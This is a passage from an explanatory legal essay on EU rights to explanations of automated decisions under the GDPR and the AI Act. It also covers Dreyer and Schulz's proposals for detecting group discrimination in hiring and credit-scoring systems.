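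The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that Article 15(1)(h) gives the person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of its result. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. If Dun & Bradstreet's actual profiling differed from what it told CK, it must explain the actual profiling. She is also entitled to see the credit profile itself.

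The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough. A controller also cannot refuse to explain on the ground that its system is complicated. For profiling like CK's, the judges suggested it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The rejected job applicant could learn that with 30 points for continuity instead of 10, she would have scored 62 and passed. Such an explanation is often easier to understand than a set of weights, and it may reveal less of the model.

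The Court derived all this mainly from the right to contest. People who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively state their point of view or challenge it. Dreyer and Schulz gave this purpose too little weight when they asked only whether reasons would expose discrimination. Most of their conclusion still holds. They were right that a person can demand an explanation of her own result that she can understand, and that the controller need not hand over its code. The Court required an explanation of the procedure and the result, but did not require the controller to show that its criteria were good. It did not clearly confirm their view that the person must learn the weights, since the comparison it suggested can be made without them.

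The judgment also contradicts Wachter and colleagues, who denied that the right exists, and comes close to Selbst and Powles, who tied the information to what a person needs to exercise her rights. It gives some indirect support to the second reading of "logic involved". The Court did not ban opaque systems, but a controller that cannot explain its own results will breach Article 15 as soon as somebody asks. The Court said that the information duties and the right of access form a whole, but notice and access still differ because a controller cannot explain a result before it has one.

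The Court went further than Dreyer and Schulz on trade secrets. They had left the controller to balance the interests, subject to later review. The Court requires a controller that considers information protected to give it to the supervisory authority or court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person receives. The same applies to third parties' data, such as the other scores on the expert's list. The Court also held that the GDPR precludes a rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret.

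A company can therefore no longer end the matter by calling its method secret. But the person still needs an authority or court to look at the withheld material, and that can take years. More than five years passed between CK's final victory in 2019 and the ruling in Luxembourg, after which the case went back to Vienna.

### The separate right under the AI Act

Since 2024 the EU has also had a general law on artificial intelligence, the *EU AI Act*. Article 86 entitles a person to obtain from the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, except the critical infrastructure systems under point 2. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the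 person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes recruitment software and credit assessment.

The main difference from the GDPR is that Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be solely automated. If a recruiter rejects an applicant after considering a software ranking, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR may not entitle her to information about the logic involved, but Article 86 would still entitle her to learn what part the ranking played. This fills much of the gap that Dreyer and Schulz found for decision support systems, though only for the uses listed in Annex III and only once a decision has been taken. Article 86 does not apply where EU law already provides such a right, as the GDPR does for solely automated decisions.

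It is less clear when people can rely on Article 86 of the AI Act. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July. The Omnibus postponed parts of the Act, including the first three sections of Chapter III, which will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and the Omnibus does not mention it, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026.

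This may not have much effect yet, for two reasons. First, the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is also in the postponed part, so arguably no system meets the definition on which Article 86 depends until December 2027. Second, the European Parliament and Council kept a transitional rule for older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An employer could therefore argue that recruitment software it already uses will stay outside Article 86 even after December 2027, unless someone substantially redesigns it.

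## Why individual rights leave groups and society exposed, and what the authors proposed

An applicant who learns why software rejected her still doesn't know how it treated everyone else. Dreyer and Schulz build their central argument on this limit. It has five premises:

1. To find systematic discrimination, someone has to compare many decisions or examine the system itself.
2. The GDPR gives people information only about their own case, in terms a lay person can follow.
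3. Controllers must check their own systems, but they do so internally and look for risks to individuals.
4. Supervisory authorities can inspect a system in depth, but they can only enforce the GDPR, which protects individual rights.
5. Researchers and other outside experts have no right of access.

Dreyer and Schulz conclude that the GDPR protects groups only incidentally, and societal interests such as pluralism hardly at all.

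### A pattern no applicant can see

In a hypothetical example, an employer's software decides on 1,000 job applications without human involvement, half from group A and half from group B. It invites 30 percent of group A to an interview but only 15 percent of group B.

| | Applicants | Invited | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| Group B | 500 | 75 | 425 |

All 775 rejected applicants ask for an explanation, and the employer answers each of them truthfully. One learns that she lost the points she needed because of a gap in her employment history, another that his test result was too low. None of them can tell from these answers that members of group A were twice as likely to get an interview. To see that, someone needs all 1,000 decisions and each applicant's group.

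The figures do not prove that the employer broke the law. Group A may have been better qualified on average, or the employer may have a good reason for a criterion that disadvantages group B. But nobody will ask for that reason without seeing the figures, and human review of single cases doesn't reveal them. If a reviewer reverses ten rejections, ten people get interviews, but the software treats the next 1,000 applicants as before.

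The first premise is too broad, however. Software that deducts points for being a woman does so for every woman, so one accurate explanation would expose the rule. Comparing many cases becomes necessary when a neutral criterion, such as unbroken employment, affects one group more than another. People can also pool what they learn individually. In 2018 the OpenSCHUFA campaign asked people to request their credit reports from SCHUFA and donate them for analysis. But such a collection includes only volunteers' reports, so it is more useful for spotting a possible pattern than for measuring it.

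### What controllers must check themselves

The employer could draw up the table in minutes, and several GDPR duties might prompt it to. Article 25, on "privacy by design", requires controllers to consider data protection from the start of development and for as long as the system runs. They must take technical measures, such as replacing names with pseudonyms, and organisational ones, such as staff training. How much they must do depends on the risks and the cost, and authorities can fine those who do too little. Controllers must also keep a record of their processing and, for ADM systems covered by Article 22, carry out a data protection impact assessment. In Germany, anyone who has to carry out such an assessment must also appoint a data protection officer.

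Dreyer and Schulz expect these duties to make controllers more aware of risks to individuals. They also see some benefit for groups, because one faulty rule can violate the rights of hundreds of people at once, which gives the controller a reason to look at the whole system. But the checks remain internal, so if the employer draws up the table and doesn't act on it, the applicants will never know.

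Section 31 BDSG requires controllers to use recognised mathematical methods for scoring, but the GDPR only recommends "appropriate" methods, in the non-binding recital 71. Dreyer and Schulz would treat the use of a recognised method as evidence that the controller has followed the state of the art. They do not want to make such methods compulsory, because controllers might then all use the same few, making systems less diverse.

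Dreyer and Schulz wrongly include in their list of duties internal data protection rules that they say Article 47 makes compulsory for ADM systems. Article 47 concerns binding corporate rules, which the European Commission's *What are binding corporate rules?* describes as policies for transferring personal data outside the EU within a group of companies. An employer that sends no data abroad does not need them. Dreyer and Schulz also cite point (e) of Article 47's first paragraph, which ends at point (c) in the text on GDPR.eu's *Art. 47 GDPR Binding corporate rules*. The later Völkerrechtsblog article cites the second paragraph instead, but still lists these rules beside the general duties. The error makes the GDPR's internal safeguards look slightly stronger than they are. It does not affect the main argument, and Article 24 separately requires internal data protection policies where they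 are proportionate.

### What supervisory authorities can find

Under Article 58, a supervisory authority can demand information, enter premises, carry out audits, and demand access to personal data and equipment. It is not limited to a single case or to what a lay person would understand. It could obtain all 1,000 applications and the software, and draw up the table itself.

Dreyer and Schulz concede that this lets audits address dangers to groups, because systematic discrimination violates the rights of many individuals. Yet in the same chapter they write that the GDPR does not allow outsiders to examine a system's logic to establish structural discrimination, even though an authority's audit does exactly that. In their conclusion, they write more accurately that independent third parties, such as researchers and technical experts, have no right to inspect the system.

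Schulz therefore goes further than his own study when he says in the Hans-Bredow-Institut notice that the GDPR is "blind" to systematic discrimination against entire groups. Authorities have the power to look for such discrimination, but they may not use it. Dreyer and Schulz point to their limited capacity and their dependence on complaints. An applicant in group B who has received a plausible explanation has little reason to complain.

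What the authority can do about the table depends on law outside the GDPR. In *Potenziale von Künstlicher Intelligenz mit Blick auf das Datenschutzrecht*, a report written while the AI Act was still a draft, Borges concludes that data protection law itself clearly does not prohibit discrimination and protects against it only indirectly. For example, a company that relies on its "legitimate interests" to process data usually has no such interest in processing that leads to an unlawful result. The GDPR also restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, partly to prevent discrimination.

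This indirect protection works only where another law prohibits the discrimination. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act does so for employment and standardised mass transactions, but it does not cover most other contracts. So the authority may be able to act against the employer in the example, unless the difference between the groups is adequately justified. If a landlord or business may lawfully discriminate in a particular contract, Borges finds it hard to see how data protection law could forbid it.

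Borges is also more sceptical than Dreyer and Schulz about privacy by design. If an employer trains its software on past applications in which the successful candidates were always white, the software may learn to reject Black candidates even if every record is accurate. He argues that a duty to build data protection law's requirements into the system does not help here, because that law does not deal with wrong conclusions from correct data.

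Philipp Hacker was more optimistic in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He proposed combining the two fields, so that anti-discrimination law defines what counts as discrimination and the GDPR's enforcement tools help uncover it. His proposal suits the example because rejected applicants cannot prove discrimination without data about the other applicants, which an authority can get.

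### One person rejected everywhere

The argument holds better for the study's other case, in which many similar systems reject the same person. Suppose ten shops each use a test that wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in five. The probability that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is about one in ten million (0.2 to the power of 10) if the tests' errors are independent, but one in five if all the shops use the same test.

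These numbers are invented, and real tests share assumptions, so their errors would not be fully independent. Each shop wrongly rejects the same share of suitable applicants in both situations, so an audit of any one shop would find no difference, and all of them could have complied with the GDPR. Discrimination against a group consists of many individual disadvantages, each of which may be unlawful, but here the harm arises because the shops all chose the same product. The GDPR doesn't require anyone to track which systems a whole industry uses.

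A data protection authority that audits many companies might notice that a few systems dominate a field. Article 57 of the GDPR tells authorities to inform the public about the risks of data processing, and Dreyer and Schulz suggest using this task to warn about such dominance. The authority would have to keep its warnings general, because it may not denounce a company that has broken no rule. It also could not order anyone to switch to another system.

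### Should data protection law do this at all?

Dreyer and Schulz look for ways to extend the GDPR, but they doubt that a law about individual rights should also protect the interests of the general public. They think such aims already strain the law's structure and could overload instruments designed to protect individuals. They add that data protection authorities have become highly specialised representatives of one interest, so a debate about governing ADM systems must include others.

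As an example of a problem outside data protection, Dreyer and Schulz describe an employee who has to decide whether to follow a system's recommendation. If she is liable for a mistake after overruling the software, but not after following it, it is rational for her to follow it. Liability law then determines how much she uses her own judgement, whatever the GDPR requires about her freedom to decide.

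This is a good reason to regulate system diversity elsewhere, but a weaker one for keeping discrimination out of data protection audits. Equal treatment is also an individual right, and the authority already has access to the files that would show a violation.

### More impact assessments

The most developed proposal within the GDPR uses Article 35(4), under which authorities must publish lists of processing that always requires an impact assessment. Dreyer and Schulz want to extend the assessment duty to ADM systems outside Article 22, including those that only support a human decision or whose decisions have smaller effects. Controllers would have to consider risks early, and authorities could check whether they had. The study's German summary and the Hans-Bredow-Institut notice wrongly describe these systems as exempt from the GDPR itself, because an authority cannot impose GDPR duties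 on processing that the GDPR does not cover.

The proposal was partly unnecessary. Dreyer and Schulz assume that the existing duty to carry out an impact assessment covers only systems within Article 22. But Article 35(3)(a) refers to decisions "based on" automated evaluation and does not say "solely". The Article 29 Working Party therefore took it to include decisions involving a human, if their effects are serious enough. On this reading, a bank whose employees use a score to decide on loans already needs an assessment.

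Lists can still make the duty clearer and extend it to less serious decisions. The German authorities' joint list for the private sector, published in 2018, includes the use of artificial intelligence to evaluate personal aspects of people, and does not limit this to fully automated decisions. This is close to what Dreyer and Schulz wanted. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would replace the national lists with one for the whole EU.

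Dreyer and Schulz did not examine whether a wider duty would be proportionate for small and medium-sized companies. The proposal also leaves the main weakness in place, because these assessments would still be internal and concern risks to individuals.

### Confidential review by experts

Most applicants cannot check these systems, but outside experts could, since they understand them and have a reason to study them. To give experts access without exposing trade secrets, Dreyer and Schulz suggest an "in camera" procedure, similar to a closed court hearing, in which independent experts examine a system under a duty of confidentiality. The experts could see the data and source code, or only internal documents such as the impact assessment. The law could expressly instruct them to consider societal aims, which an authority enforcing the GDPR cannot consider. Dreyer and Schulz reject as disproportionate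 the more radical demand that companies publish their software and internal decisions.

The drawback is that the public, including civil society groups, would learn about the system only indirectly. A second body of inspectors might also duplicate the work of the data protection authorities.

The EU has since created a related procedure for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data. They must be independent of commercial interests and able to keep the data secure, and their research must concern systemic risks, such as harm to fundamental rights and media pluralism. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger trade secrets. The rules for these applications took effect in October 2025.

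Article 40 deals with the problem of publicity better than the 2018 proposal, because researchers must commit to publishing their results free of charge. Unlike the GDPR, it also concerns society as a whole. But it covers few of the decisions that worried Dreyer and Schulz. Researchers can apply for data from LinkedIn, which the Commission has designated as a very large platform, but not from a bank or an employer that screens applications with its own software.

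### Testing a system from outside

An evaluator can also use black-box testing, which means sending a system many artificial cases and inferring its rules from the answers. To test the employer's software, she might submit 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for a career gap. If the software invites far fewer of the applicants with a gap, she knows that gaps matter and roughly how much. She never sees the code, so the company keeps most of its secrets.

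Dreyer and Schulz note that large-scale testing would require companies to provide a programming interface through which the tester's software can submit cases. They doubt that the method scales well, and leave open who should pay for the tests and take responsibility for them. Choosing the cases is also difficult. A tester who changes only the sex stated on the form would miss a disadvantage to women that arises from career gaps. Even a perfect test would not settle what counts as fair. Dreyer and Schulz ask who should choose the measure and how different examiners can arrive at consistent standards.

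Borges regards testing as the most promising approach because a machine, unlike a human recruiter, will reliably repeat its decision when given the same input, unless someone has changed the machine. He adds that the necessary testing infrastructure did not yet exist.

The EU has not introduced a general right for outsiders to test such systems. Article 77 of the AI Act gives a narrower power to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. If the documents on a high-risk system do not show whether someone has violated those rights, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, to organise technical tests. This power will matter mainly from December 2027, when the postponed rules on high-risk systems begin to apply.

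### Smaller proposals

Dreyer and Schulz treat several other options more briefly:

- **Codes of conduct.** An industry could write its own code under Article 40 GDPR and promise outside evaluation in it. Companies know their systems well and can update a code quickly, but effective self-regulation often needs a framework set by the state.
- **National opening clauses.** Where the GDPR lets member states add rules, Germany could forbid automated decisions based on sensitive data even with consent. Systems could still discriminate through other characteristics that correlate with the sensitive ones, and national exceptions would fragment EU law.
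- **Cartel law.** It can act against a dominant supplier, but many companies build their systems in-house, and its remedies are economic. Dreyer and Schulz consider it a weak tool for diversity.
- **Media law.** Diversity duties could apply to platforms that select news. They would regulate the selection people see and not the process behind it. Germany's Interstate Media Treaty has prohibited large intermediaries from discriminating against journalistic content since 2020.

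Competition and consumer law have changed more. Dreyer and Schulz expected lawsuits by competitors and consumer associations to enforce data protection faster than authorities do, but thought differing judgments might weaken the authorities' position. The Court of Justice has since confirmed that the GDPR lets national law allow such lawsuits by consumer associations (*Meta Platforms Ireland*, 2022) and competitors (*Lindenapotheke*, 2024). A consumer association does not need a mandate from the people affected. Since October 2023, German associations have also been able to sue for compensation on behalf of many consumers.

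These claimants still have to prove a violation, and Dreyer and Schulz pointed out that such claimants usually see only individual cases. A collective action combines many cases, but a consumer association representing rejected applicants still lacks the files of those who were invited.

### The AI Act's duties on bias

The AI Act puts the first duty on the provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. This addresses Borges's example of accurate records from which software learns to discriminate. The duty applies before anyone has received a decision, so it does not depend on a rejected applicant suspecting discrimination.

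To check for bias, however, the provider may need to know who belongs to which group. The table above requires this information, but the GDPR restricts its use if the groups differ by ethnic origin or health. The Digital Omnibus on AI addresses this conflict in a new Article 4a. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 4a* exceptionally allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Its second paragraph extends the permission to organisations that use such systems and to other AI systems, but expressly creates no duty to look for bias.

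Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain organisations to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify the groups of people the system is likely to affect and the specific risks to them, and report the results to the market surveillance authority. This goes beyond the GDPR's impact assessment because it expressly mentions groups and the results do not stay inside the organisation.

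Both articles are in the postponed part of the Act, so they apply to recruitment and credit systems only from 2 December 2027. The exemption for older systems also applies here.

The duty in Article 27 is also limited to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A bank will have to assess how its credit scoring affects different groups, but the duty won't cover a private retailer that screens job applicants, like the companies that rejected Kyle Behm.
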